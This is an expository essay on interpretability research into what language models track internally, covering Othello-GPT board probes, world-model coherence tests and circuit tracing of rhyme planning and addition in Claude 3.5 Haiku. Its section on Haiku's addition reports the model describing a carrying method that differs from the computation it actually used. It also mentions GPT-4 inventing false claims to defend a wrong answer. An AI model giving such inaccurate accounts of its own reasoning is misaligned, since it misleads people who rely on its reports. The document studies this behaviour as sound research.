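A lower loss doesn't prove that a model is keeping track of anything. In *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models*, Feng and Frank (2026) trained small models on 100,000 words of recorded speech from the homes of individual children. Each child's model predicted new speech from that home better than speech from other homes, by 0.77 bits per word. About 95% of this advantage came from words that weren't in the model's training data, such as names and household terms. A simple program that counted which words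 followed the previous four produced nearly the same pattern of similarities between homes. Local word statistics can therefore account for much of what looks like knowledge of a particular home.

There is more direct evidence that language models track objects in stories. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (Drożdż and Heilbron, 2026) tests them on short narratives in which characters carry objects from place to place. The question was where an object ended up, and a base model was correct if it gave the right location a higher probability than a wrong one. Accuracy in the Pythia family rose from 53.5% at 70 million parameters to 89.6% at 12 billion, and matched human accuracy from 410 million. The 48 human participants had at most 40 seconds to read each story and 15 seconds to answer, so the comparison is with people reading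 quickly, without time to check their answers.

The models still performed well when the objects had invented names or were out of place in the scene, so they probably weren't relying on where such objects usually are. Their answers followed the moves in the story, which counts in their favour on the sensitivity test. Instruction tuning made models up to 52 percentage points better at stating an object's location when asked, but no better at assigning the correct location the higher probability, because pretraining had already produced the ability to track objects.

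Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models*, studied three models and found components that were more active the more a text read like a story. Switching these off increased the loss most on strongly narrative texts and made the models' writing less like a story, although results on benchmarks were mixed. The components evidently help to produce narrative, but the experiment doesn't show which facts about a particular story they represent.

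### Heads that continue earlier patterns

Researchers understand in some detail one way that models keep a story consistent. Each layer of a transformer runs several attention operations, called heads, in parallel, and each head learns its own way of scoring which earlier tokens matter. In Eldan and Li's one-layer model, one head made most words attend to the characters' names, and another linked "the" and "a" to "banana", the object the characters were looking for.

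An induction head does something more general. Suppose a story introduces Lucy Pell and later reaches the word "Lucy" again. The model can then predict "Pell" in two steps:

1. A head in an earlier layer adds to each token's vector a record of the token before it. The vector for "Pell" now includes the information that "Lucy" came just before.
2. At the second "Lucy", the induction head, in a later layer, looks for a position whose record matches "Lucy". It finds "Pell", gives it most of the attention and raises the score for "Pell" as the next token.

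The procedure works for a surname that the model has never seen, so it meets one requirement of the generality test. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) found in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that these heads form during a short period early in training, when models also become much better at using earlier parts of the context. Removing the heads from small models took away most of that improvement. For large models, the evidence that the heads cause the improvement was mainly this timing. Some of the heads match not only identical tokens but also similar ones, such as a word and its translation.

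The two steps need two layers. This is consistent with the one-layer model's trouble with context, though Eldan and Li did not test whether missing induction heads caused it. Induction heads could supply Lucy's surname by finding an earlier match, but working out that she needs rescuing takes more than that.

### How the choice of tokens can spoil a text

A model that predicts well can still produce bad text if the software chooses poorly from its probabilities. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) had GPT-2 continue 5,000 openings from web pages. When the software always took the most likely token, about 74% of the continuations fell into repetition. GPT-2's perplexity was 1.5 on these continuations and 12.4 on human writing, which means the continuations were much more predictable to the model. People seldom keep choosing the most expected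 word, perhaps because readers gain little from reading what they already expect.

Each time a phrase repeats, a model gives a higher probability to another repetition. *Induction Head Toxicity Mechanistically Explains Repetition Curse in Large Language Models* (2025) attributes such loops to induction heads dominating the output and crowding out other heads. If so, the mechanism that keeps Lucy's surname the same would also make a model keep repeating a bad sentence.

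When Holtzman and colleagues drew tokens from the full set of probabilities, the texts hardly ever looped, but they drifted into nonsense, with a perplexity of 22.7. Thousands of unsuitable tokens each have a tiny probability, and these add up. If they total 5% at each step, the chance of drawing at least one within 20 tokens is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Top-p sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced, excludes the least likely tokens. With the cut-off at 95% of the total probability, perplexity was 13.1, close to the human figure, and repetition was almost as rare as in human text.

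How much the method matters depends on the model. Eldan and Li gave several models an opening in which a man tries to take a girl's cat, and always picked the most likely token. The largest GPT-2 had the man threaten her with court, then jail, then the hospital, the morgue and the crematorium, and the girl refused in nearly the same words each time. A 28-million-parameter model trained on the stories finished the tale in a few sentences without looping, using the same method. (In its version, the man runs off with the cat.)

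Developers still disagree about the best sampling method. In *Turning Up the Heat*, Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024) proposed dropping every token whose probability is below a set fraction of the top token's, so the cut-off rises when the top token is more probable. Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the evidence in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* and found no clear advantage over older methods. Sampling also can't add variety that the probabilities lack. Finke and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini overused certain phrases even at high temperatures, so they told it which letter and part of speech each story should start with.

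### Do small errors have to add up?

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued in talks in 2023 that long answers from autoregressive models are bound to go wrong. If each token has a 1% chance of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, the chance that 100 tokens all stay inside it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. For 1,000 tokens, it is about 0.00004.

The arithmetic is right, but it applies only if errors are independent and permanent. If 100 wrong tokens fall independently across 100 texts of 100 tokens each, about 37 texts will have none. If all 100 are in one text, the other 99 will have none, although the error rate per token is the same. Real errors cluster because some prompts are much harder than others and only a few tokens in a text decide anything important.

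A writer can also correct errors, for example by fixing a wrong sum two lines later and still reaching the right answer. Suppose that at each token, a text on track goes off track with probability 0.01, and a text off track returns with probability 0.2. In the long run, departures and returns balance, so the share of tokens that are off track is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.2), or about 4.8%. That long-run share stays the same however long the text gets.

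DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, often wrote solutions to competition problems that ran to thousands of tokens. If errors were independent and permanent, a 77.9% success rate on 5,000-token solutions would allow only about one error in 20,000 tokens. But the model's developers reported that it had learned to go back over its earlier steps and try other approaches. Unlike pretraining, reinforcement learning had given it practice in continuing from its own mistakes.

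LeCun's worry is more serious where one mistake makes further mistakes more likely. Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied this in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*. GPT-4 would give a wrong yes or no answer and then make false claims to support it. When asked about those claims separately, it identified 87% of them as false. It had made these further mistakes because it kept its later sentences consistent with a wrong first answer.

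### How standards get into the predictions

A coherent text can still be false, rude or badly argued. Models often avoid these faults because the people who wrote most of their training text were trying to meet standards. A travel writer tries to put each city in the right country, and a mathematician crosses out a line that doesn't follow. They sometimes fail, but they succeed often enough to leave patterns in what they write. Arguments, for example, usually end with the conclusion that their premises support, so a model predicts better if it favours that conclusion. For an argument it has never seen, it needs some way to identify which conclusion the premises support.

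The TinyStories models learned such patterns from stories written by other models, which had learned from people. In one prompt, a character asks their mother whether cows can fly. The models with 1, 2.5 and 8.3 million parameters had the mother say yes, and the one with 28 million had her say no. In another prompt, Jack promises Mary his apple if she gives him her banana, and she gives him the banana. Of seven models trained on the stories, only the one with 33 million parameters and four layers had Jack give her the apple. Readers can judge the ending by whether Jack keeps his promise, although the training objective contains nothing about promises.

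Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, argue that the next-token objective alone explains too little about what a model does. If one model is trained to answer questions about baseball and another to give baking advice, both predict the next token, so that can't explain why the baseball model is bad at telling someone how to whisk an egg. The explanation has to include the relations among tokens that each model has learned.

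They add that a thing's function can change. Play-Doh was a wallpaper cleaner until its makers began to improve it as a toy, and post-training similarly reshapes a text predictor to answer questions. Post-training might then set a standard of correctness for the model's answers, much as natural selection might for the frog's nervous system.

Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, stresses that none of this guarantees logical output. He proposes two measures, ε and δ. ε is the most that a model's probabilities change when someone rewords a prompt without altering its logic, and δ is how far the probability of a valid conclusion can fall below 1. Suppose a model gives "apple" a probability of 0.9 after one wording of Jack's promise and 0.7 after another, with the rest going to "banana" each time. Then ε is at least 0.2 and δ is at least 0.3. Both would be zero for a perfectly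 logical model, but the training objective rewards low values only to the extent that the data displays them. Højer concludes that a model's apparent reasoning reflects regularities in its data, and that researchers should call it inference in the statistical sense.

He is right that training offers no guarantee, but people's judgements also shift with the wording. On Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's account, a mind can have a rule and still break it often. Low values of ε and δ would not settle the question either, because they could come from one general procedure or from many separate habits. Researchers have to look inside the network to tell which.

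## A model trained on Othello moves

The board game Othello suits this kind of search because its rules determine exactly which moves are legal, and a simple program can work out the true position after any list of moves. Two players, one playing black and the other white, take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour.

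Suppose A4 is empty, the next two squares in its row, B4 and C4, hold white discs, and D4 holds a black one. Black can play A4, because the new disc would trap the two white ones. If D4 were white and the square beyond it empty, the move would be illegal unless another line through A4 allowed it. The black disc on D4 is therefore a reason for the move, in the sense that it makes the move legal.

### Training on lists of moves

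In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in a game. Each game was a list of the squares played, and each of the 60 squares that players can fill had its own token. The lists contained no information about a board, discs or colours. The vectors for the tokens started out random, so nothing marked B4 as a neighbour of C4. One version of the model learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, and another from about 140,000 championship games.

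The loss contains no rules of Othello, but a model can lower it by predicting legal moves. If a position has ten legal moves and the players choose among them at random, the lowest average loss is 2.303, which a model reaches by giving each move a probability of 0.1. A model that spread its probability evenly over 40 empty squares would have a loss of 3.689. In random games the likely moves are exactly the legal ones, but in ordinary writing the likely statements are not always true, because people often write things that are false.

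On games it had not seen, the top prediction of the model trained on random games was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the model trained on championship games and 93.29% for an untrained one. To check for memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another model without any game that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. It still made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time, so it could not have been reciting games.

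### Reading the board from the model's vectors

Li and colleagues then used probes to look for a representation of the board inside the model. A probe is a small, separate classifier that predicts some fact from a model's internal vector. An ordinary program works out whether the square D4 is black, white or empty after each list of moves. The probe learns to predict this from the vector Othello-GPT computes for the same list, and the researchers then test it on positions they held back from its training.

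The best probes got 1.7% of squares wrong. A powerful probe might compute the board itself from traces of the moves, so Li and colleagues also trained probes on an untrained network. Those got at least 25% of squares wrong, which suggests that training had put most of the information in the network's vectors. But the successful probes were small neural networks. Linear probes, which only take weighted sums of the numbers in a vector, got more than 20% of squares wrong.

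Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the model codes each square as "mine", "theirs" or "empty" from the point of view of the player about to move. Linear probes for these categories classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with about 75% for the earlier linear probes, which used black, white and empty. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, confirmed the result and explained why this coding is natural. The model predicts black's moves and white's moves in turn, and the rule for a legal move is the same for both when the discs are labelled "mine" and "theirs". Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello and found that they also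 learned the layout of the board.

### Flipping a square

A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model might not use it. Li and colleagues therefore changed the model's vectors partway through the calculation until the probe's output for one square changed, then let the model finish its prediction. In the example, they would change the probe's output for D4 from black to white and check whether the model stopped predicting A4.

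They did this for 1,000 positions. If the altered board had eight legal moves, for example, they took the model's eight most likely moves and counted the illegal moves it included and the legal moves it missed. The average was 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 when they left the vectors alone and scored the predictions against the altered board. Each wrong pick counts as two errors, one for the illegal move and one for the legal move it displaced, so 0.12 means about six wrong picks in 100 positions. On another 1,000 boards that no legal game could reach, the average was 0.06. The model could not have met those boards in training, so it must have combined the states of the squares in a way that also works for positions it was not trained on.

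Nanda and colleagues got the same effect more simply. They added one probe direction, for "mine" or "theirs", to the vector at each layer, with an average of 0.10 errors. They could also erase a disc by adding the direction for "empty".

This is strong evidence on the cause test. The colour of D4 makes A4 legal, and the model's internal state for D4 changes whether it predicts A4. These results are hard to reconcile with a deviant causal chain, because a clumsy disturbance of the vectors would spoil the predictions, and instead they became right for a different board. The model also did well on sensitivity. Li and colleagues mapped how much each square's state affected the top prediction. In the model trained on random games, the squares that mattered were almost always the ones that made the move legal. In the championship model many other squares mattered too, as expected from training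 on games by experts trying to win.

Millière and Buckner say that for an internal state to represent something, it must carry information about that thing and the system must use the information. Probes test whether the state carries the information, and interventions test whether the system uses it. Training shaped these states because they helped to predict legal moves, so it could also set a standard of correctness for them, as evolution might for the frog's. On that account, the model misrepresents D4 after the intervention, and its move is a mistake about the actual game.

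### Many local rules of thumb

*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024), an interim report on the model's internal workings, concludes that the model probably works out the board by combining many independent rules, each covering a small part of the board. A person would replay the game move by move, turning over discs, but the model is a transformer with only eight layers, too few to replay up to 60 moves one after another.

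One of these rules is roughly that if someone has played A4, and B4 and C4 are not blank, then B4, C4 and D4 are more likely to be "theirs". This is often right, because a move at A4 tends to turn over the discs next to it. It is wrong when B4 or C4 is "mine", and later layers have to correct the result. The researchers also found 610 neurons, individual units within a layer, that responded almost exclusively to patterns of discs that make one move legal. Switching off one such neuron in the middle layers reduced the probability of its move by only about 1.5% on average. Other neurons mostly tracked how far the game had gone, which helps because corner squares are rarely playable early on.

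Nanda and colleagues also found that, from about the middle of a game, the model often computed the right set of legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. Simpler cues may be enough when few empty squares are left. Flipping a square in these late positions still changed the predictions correctly, with an average of 0.112 errors, so the model seems to use both the board and the simpler cues.

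A bag of rules does not necessarily count against the model. Readers who commented on the report pointed out that an ordinary program for checking legal moves also runs a long series of local checks. If a computer ran them all at once, an observer might see no algorithm there either. Claude 3.5 Haiku, the subject of the next section, also adds numbers along parallel pathways. Much depends on whether the local rules are copies of one short rule or a mix of different ones. The researchers could not rule out a single compact algorithm. But the neurons they found were tied to particular squares, and a check learned separately for each square would fail a strict version of the generality test, because what the model had learned about one corner would not carry over to another.

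### Good predictions from an incoherent map

A model's next move can be legal even if the model has learned very little about the position. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, give the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that ignores the position and gives every column a probability of one seventh names a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

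The researchers therefore designed a stricter test. Two different lists of moves can lead to the same position, after which the same continuations are legal. They sampled continuations from a model after one list and checked whether the model also allowed them after the other. A model that allowed all of them would get a perfect score of 1.

They applied it to transformers trained on directions for taxi journeys through Manhattan, a network of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each journey gave a starting point, a destination and a list of turns such as "north" or "east". The model trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97% of new pairs of places. Its top prediction for the next turn was almost always legal, and a linear probe could identify the current intersection from its vectors 91% of the time, but the model scored 0.10 on the stricter test.

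The researchers also added detours by replacing some of the model's turns with random legal ones. The table gives the share of journeys, or of Othello games, that stayed legal throughout.

| Training data | Same-position test | No detours | Detour at 1% of steps | Detour at 10% of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan, shortest routes | 0.10 | 99% | 69% | 8% |
| Manhattan, random routes | 0.50 | 99% | 99% | 100% |
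| Othello, championship games | 0.00 | 100% | 66% | 5% |
| Othello, random games | 0.98 | 100% | 99% | 97% |

The researchers drew the map implied by the random-route model's routes, and it included streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. A true map with random errors added at the model's error rate was much closer to Manhattan, so occasional random errors don't fully explain the model's mistakes.

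In the Othello rows, the model trained on random games, in which Li and colleagues flipped squares most successfully, nearly passes the stricter test. Whatever local rules it uses, together they produce a coherent board. The model trained on championship games has the same design but fails. Its training games were less varied and far fewer, so the comparison can't show which of the two caused the failure, but training on random routes also helped in Manhattan. Expert games and shortest routes cover only a small part of the possible games and routes, so a model can predict them well without learning the structure of the rest.

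Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a model's knowledge carries over to new tasks. They trained a transformer on the orbits of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on a planet, and searched for the formula that best matched its answers. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The search returned a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and three of the formulas left out the distance. The same search found Newton's law in all five samples when applied to a simple predictor given the true masses, positions and velocities.

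If the model's answers were merely noisy, the search would also return five different formulas. The result is therefore better evidence that the model lacked Newton's law than that it had learned five other laws. The model also didn't need Newton's law for its original task. A planet's path around a single sun is an ellipse, and a model can extend an ellipse without representing forces, just as Kepler described the orbits before Newton explained them.

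The model's design also contributed. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, point out that Vafa's team had cut each coordinate into 7,000 separate tokens with random starting vectors, so the model had to learn which positions were close together and did so only roughly. Liu's team used continuous coordinates instead and added noise to the training orbits to make the model more robust. With a long context, their transformers fitted ellipses. When they could attend only to the most recent positions, they developed internal representations of the force.

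Vafa and colleagues also tested Othello models on new tasks. The models tended to treat two different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both, as though pretraining had kept only the information about the board needed to predict legal moves. Pretraining still helped the models learn to judge which colour had more discs. After further training, a transformer that had learned to predict moves did this with 96% accuracy, compared with 75% for one that started from random parameters.

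### A general procedure on top of a shortcut

*How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (Wu, Geiger and Millière, 2025) describes a task that more directly requires a general procedure. A transformer read 16-line programs and had to give the value of a variable in each. For example, if the relevant lines are "k = 2, j = k, w = j", the value of w is 2, which takes three steps to find. The chains were up to four steps long, and many of the lines in each program were irrelevant.

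The model learned in three phases. At first it learned only that the answer was a digit, and it was right about 12% of the time. Accuracy then jumped to 56% because the model had started giving the number on the first or second line, where the longer chains usually started. Much later, accuracy jumped again and ended above 99.9%.

To find out what had changed, the researchers ran the model on two programs that differed only in the starting digit and copied internal vectors from one run into the other. If a copied vector switched the answer to the other program's digit, that part of the model was carrying the value. For most programs, the value moved line by line along the chain as the calculation passed through the layers. The model kept digits and variable names in separate parts of its vectors, and swapping only the digit part changed the answer as predicted in 92% of cases.

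When the researchers left 10% of the combinations of letters and digits out of training, the model handled them as well as the ones it had seen. It also followed chains of up to 13 steps, although it had never seen more than four. But it still mostly used its old shortcut of taking the answer from the first line when the answer was there, and its accuracy fell for longer chains and for programs of unfamiliar length. The model therefore passes the generality test on most programs and fails it on some, depending on how it produces the answer.

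Probe results can also mislead. The model in this study tracked only the values it needed, so linear probes could recover the full list of variables and values only 9% of the time. That low figure might wrongly suggest that the model had no organised method. The training data mattered again. In early trials with easier programs, models learned to solve the task without following the chains, so the researchers chose a mix that made such shortcuts fail.

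### Models trained on ordinary text

The evidence on general-purpose language models is patchier, because nobody can list every situation that ordinary text might describe. The best evidence concerns how these models keep track of which facts belong to which person. Suppose a text says that Anna lives in Rome and Ben lives in Oslo. According to Wu and colleagues, Feng and Steinhardt found that models attach one marker to the vectors for "Anna" and "Rome" and a different marker to those for "Ben" and "Oslo". Every sufficiently large model they tested from the Pythia and LLaMA families did this. The markers still worked when the researchers transplanted them from one task to another, as one would expect of a general procedure.

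Models have done less well on tests of coherence. Vafa and colleagues gave GPT-4 puzzles about how three people were seated, and it solved every one in which the clues fixed the arrangement. They also gave it pairs of differently worded clues that left the same arrangements open, and asked whether various further clues were possible. Its answers matched on every further clue in only 21% of the cases tested, an inconsistency that its perfect score on the first puzzles did not reveal. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and later models may do better.

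A model's internal record can also be more accurate than its text. In another study described by Wu and colleagues, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt used probes to read pairings, such as a person with an occupation, from a model's vectors. The pairings stayed accurate even when biases or attacks led the model to write something false.

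## A rhyme and a sum inside Claude 3.5 Haiku

The Othello researchers knew in advance which facts to look for. In March 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic published a method that does not require such knowledge and applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that the company had released five months earlier. In one example, the model chooses words that lead up to a rhyme it has not yet written. In another, it adds two numbers by one method and then describes a different method.

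### Features, graphs and interventions

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) started from the view that single neurons are poor units of explanation because they often respond to several unrelated things. They trained a second network to imitate the part of each layer that processes tokens separately, and left attention as it was. Training penalised this network for imitating badly and for using many units at once. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million units, called features, only about a hundred of which are active at any one token. The researchers label a feature by reading the passages that activate it most. For example, a feature active on mentions of Texas is labelled "Texas".

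Replacing the original parts with the second network gives a replacement model, which copies the original imperfectly. The best replacement for an 18-layer research model picked the same next token as the original on half of a set of test prompts that left out the easiest cases. So for each prompt they study, the researchers add correction terms for the remaining differences and hold attention to the pattern the original model produced. The outputs then match exactly, but the two models may still compute them differently.

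With attention fixed, one feature's direct influence on another is its activation multiplied by the strength of the connection. If a "Texas" feature has an activation of 2 and a connection of 1.5 to a feature that promotes the word "Austin", it contributes 3. The sum of all such contributions determines how active the second feature becomes. An attribution graph shows the features as points and the contributions as arrows, running from the prompt to the output. The researchers then prune the graph, which typically removes nine-tenths of the points and reduces the behaviour explained by a fifth.

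The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. Researchers test it by changing features in the original. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". The graph had one path from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin" and another directly from "Dallas" to "Austin". When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features instead, the model answered "Sacramento".

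Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from the method for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they present are successes. Nobody can interpret the correction terms, and the graphs do not show why attention moved information from one token to another. A graph can therefore pass its tests and still leave out part of the mechanism.

### Writing towards a rhyme

Lindsey and colleagues asked for a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model, always taking the most likely token, continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph for "rabbit" ran through the line break, a separate token before the second line. There, the sound of "grab it" had activated features for possible last words, including "rabbit" and "habit". The researchers had expected the model to improvise instead, writing the line word by word and finding a rhyme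 only when it reached the end.

These features also influenced the middle of the line. In the graph for "like", the "rabbit" features promoted a group of features that are active before comparisons. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, the model wrote lines with no comparison, such as "His hunger was a powerful habit". They also suppressed both candidates and added a feature for "green" from another poem, which changed the last word only when they did it at the line break.

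The researchers then added "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the added word 70% of the time. After a first line ending in "light", it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". It continued another poem, about a bot whose answers were never flawed, with "who tried to be helpful and green".

"Green" does not rhyme with "light", so the added word overrode the rhyme. The 70% figure therefore measures how strongly a planned word controls the line. It doesn't measure how reliably the rhyme selects that word, or in what share of poems Haiku plans. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. For the rest, the replacement model may have lacked the right features, or Haiku may not have planned.

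### How a later word can explain an earlier one

The "rabbit" features at the line break come before the words "like" and "rabbit" and help to produce both. In that sense the model writes "like" because of the rhyme, even though the word "rabbit" comes too late to cause it. Similarly, a speaker says "an" because she is about to say "accountant".

Training that scores one token at a time can produce this behaviour. Suppose that after "His hunger was", writers heading for "rabbit" continue with "like" 60% of the time, and writers heading for "habit" do so 10% of the time. If the ending is "rabbit" with probability 0.7 and "habit" with probability 0.3, the best estimate of the probability of "like" is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 0.45. So estimating the ending is one way to predict the next word. Backpropagation also passes the loss on the last word back, through attention, to the calculations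 at the line break, so training can shape those calculations to help with a word several tokens away.

The pressure to plan may still be weak. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) suggest in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that teacher forcing reduces it. A model that fails to prepare for a rhyme is penalized slightly on the words that set it up, but then continues from a human-written line that already contains those words. Reinforcement learning may create more pressure, because the model has to continue from its own words.

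Hanna and Ameisen set two conditions for planning. An internal representation of a later word must cause the model both to produce that word (forward planning) and to write a context that suits it (backward planning). The carrot couplet meets both conditions. It also does well on the cause test, and a deviant causal chain is an unlikely explanation because the model rebuilt the line to suit its new ending.

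### Planning in other models

Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. One task was to continue "Someone who handles financial records is", where the article must be "an" if the word after it is "accountant". The two smallest models always produced "a", and only the largest reliably produced "an" when needed. Features for "accountant" were active before the model produced the article, and suppressing them made "an" less likely.

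The same models planned less in couplets. When the researchers altered the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. But the altered words leading up to the new rhyme did not make it more likely, since under the same steering the models produced it equally often after their original words. They mostly picked up the rhyme near the end of the second line, by attending back to the end of the first. This is close to the improvisation Lindsey and colleagues expected to find in Claude.

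Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, found more backward planning. They studied 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and shifted the whole internal vector at the end of the first line towards a different rhyme. Most models then produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed. They also deleted the first line and the last word of the second, and had the model fill in the missing word. It chose a word with the intended rhyme more often than chance, so the earlier words in the second line did lead towards the rhyme. The two teams may disagree partly because Hanna and Ameisen altered only the features their search found, and they say it missed many relevant ones.

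Other researchers asked whether the plan sits at the line break, as it did in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Ma and Rui (*Where's the Plan?*, 2026) replaced the vector at the line break with one from a poem with a different rhyme, one layer at a time. Jacopin (*Planning or Improvisation?*, 2026) made the same replacement in a much smaller model, but at every layer at once.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) studied the carrot couplet again in a later Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6. They trained one copy of the model to describe an internal vector in words and another to turn the description back into a vector. The description at the line break mentioned a rabbit. They changed its rabbits, habits and carrots to mice, houses and cheese, and shifted the model's vector to match the edited description.

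| Model | Change at the line break | Lines with the new ending | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Planned word added | 70% | Lindsey and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Description edited | About 50% | Fraser-Taliente and colleagues |
| Gemma-3-27B | Vector replaced | 63% at the best layer | Ma and Rui |
| Qwen3-32B, Llama-3.1-70B | Vector replaced | Near 0 | Ma and Rui |
| Gemma 2 2B | Vector replaced | 0.9%, against 0.3% with no change | Jacopin |

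The rates are only roughly comparable, because some count particular words and others count any word with the new rhyme. The 63% is also based on five pairs of poems, with rates between 40% and 90% for individual pairs.

Using probes, Ma and Rui could also read the coming rhyme from the vector at the line break in the largest Qwen and Llama models. Replacing that vector had almost no effect, so the models weren't using the information there. They relied instead on the last word of the first line. In Gemma-3-27B, five attention heads that carry information from that word to the line break accounted for about 90% of the effect.

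Jacopin also tried adding words at the line break in small models. In one of them, the added word became the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 samples, but the rhyme stayed the same. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out", where "around" was the added word and "out" kept the poem's own rhyme. Jacopin does not think this refutes the result for Claude, which he estimates is hundreds of times larger. But size cannot be the whole explanation, because Maar and colleagues could change the rhyme at the line break in a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters, while Ma and Rui could not in a Llama model with 70 billion.

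*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic's summary for general readers, says that Claude chooses the last word and then works out a sentence that ends with it. This is a fair description of how the model wrote the carrot couplet, except that it had more than one candidate word active. Many other models can rhyme without forming such a plan at the line break.

### Adding 36 and 59

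Lindsey and colleagues used the same method to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The graph contained two main pathways. One added approximate values, "near 36" and "near 60", to get a sum near 92. The other used the last digits, 6 and 9, to get a sum ending in 5, and together the two pathways produced 95.

A rough estimate is enough to identify the sum if it is less than 5 away, because numbers ending in 5 are ten apart. Here the estimate, 92, is 3 away from 95 and 7 away from 85. The model's method doesn't carry the 1 from 6 + 9 = 15 into the tens column, as a pupil would, because its estimate is already based on both whole numbers.

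The last-digit features work like a memorised addition table, but each entry covers many sums. The entry for 6 and 9 applies to 200 of the 10,000 ordered pairs of numbers from 0 to 99.

The same feature is active in text that does not look like arithmetic, such as a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the next item is the year. The volumes count up from 1959, so volume 36 appeared in 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, the model's prediction changed to 1998. This is good evidence that the model passes the generality test, since it used the same procedure in very different settings.

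### The explanation the model gave

The researchers then asked the model for the sum, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got there, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, "carried the 1", and added 3, 5 and 1 to make 9. They traced how the model produced the 95 in this conversation and found the same features as before.

The reply is partly accurate, because a feature that combines 6 and 9 did determine the last digit. But the graph shows no carrying and no separate sum of the tens, and the reply leaves out the estimate of the sum's size.

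Lindsey and colleagues explain the mismatch by saying that the model learned to add and to explain addition in different ways. Any internal method that produces "95" lowers the loss on "95", and training happened to produce this one. An explanation lowers the loss when it resembles what people write, and people who learned addition at school write about carrying. The pretraining objective does not compare the explanation with the features that produced the answer. Preference training may not correct the mismatch either, since a rater who checked the reply would find its arithmetic correct.

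The relevant information was still available when the model explained itself. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues point out in *State over Tokens* (2025) that a model rebuilds the same internal states from the earlier tokens at every step (in practice, software stores them to save time). Attention could therefore have drawn on the states that produced the 95, but pretraining did not specifically reward this.

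The explanation fails the report test because it gives a good justification for 95 but doesn't describe the process that produced it. Ana's "it rained" would fail in the same way if she had worn her boots to show them off. The difference matters to anyone trying to predict the model's mistakes, because a pupil who forgets to carry gets 85, whereas a poor estimate of the answer's size could lead to 85 or 105.

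People's reports about themselves may have a similar weakness. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) cites the philosopher Peter Carruthers, who holds that people learn what they believe and intend by interpreting their own behaviour and other cues, much as they interpret other people. If he is right, a person's account of her own reasoning can also be a plausible reconstruction. The paper applies the same point to descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's internal vectors written by a model trained to interpret them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that these descriptions sometimes include false details.

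### Carrying in other models

The graph for 36 + 59 could have missed a carry, so evidence from other models is useful. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) proposes that some medium-sized models represent numbers on a helix and add them somewhat like hours on a clock. Position around a helix can encode a number's last digit and position along it can encode size, which resembles Claude's two pathways. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) describes researchers as divided, with some finding an algorithm of this kind and others finding a collection of rules of thumb.

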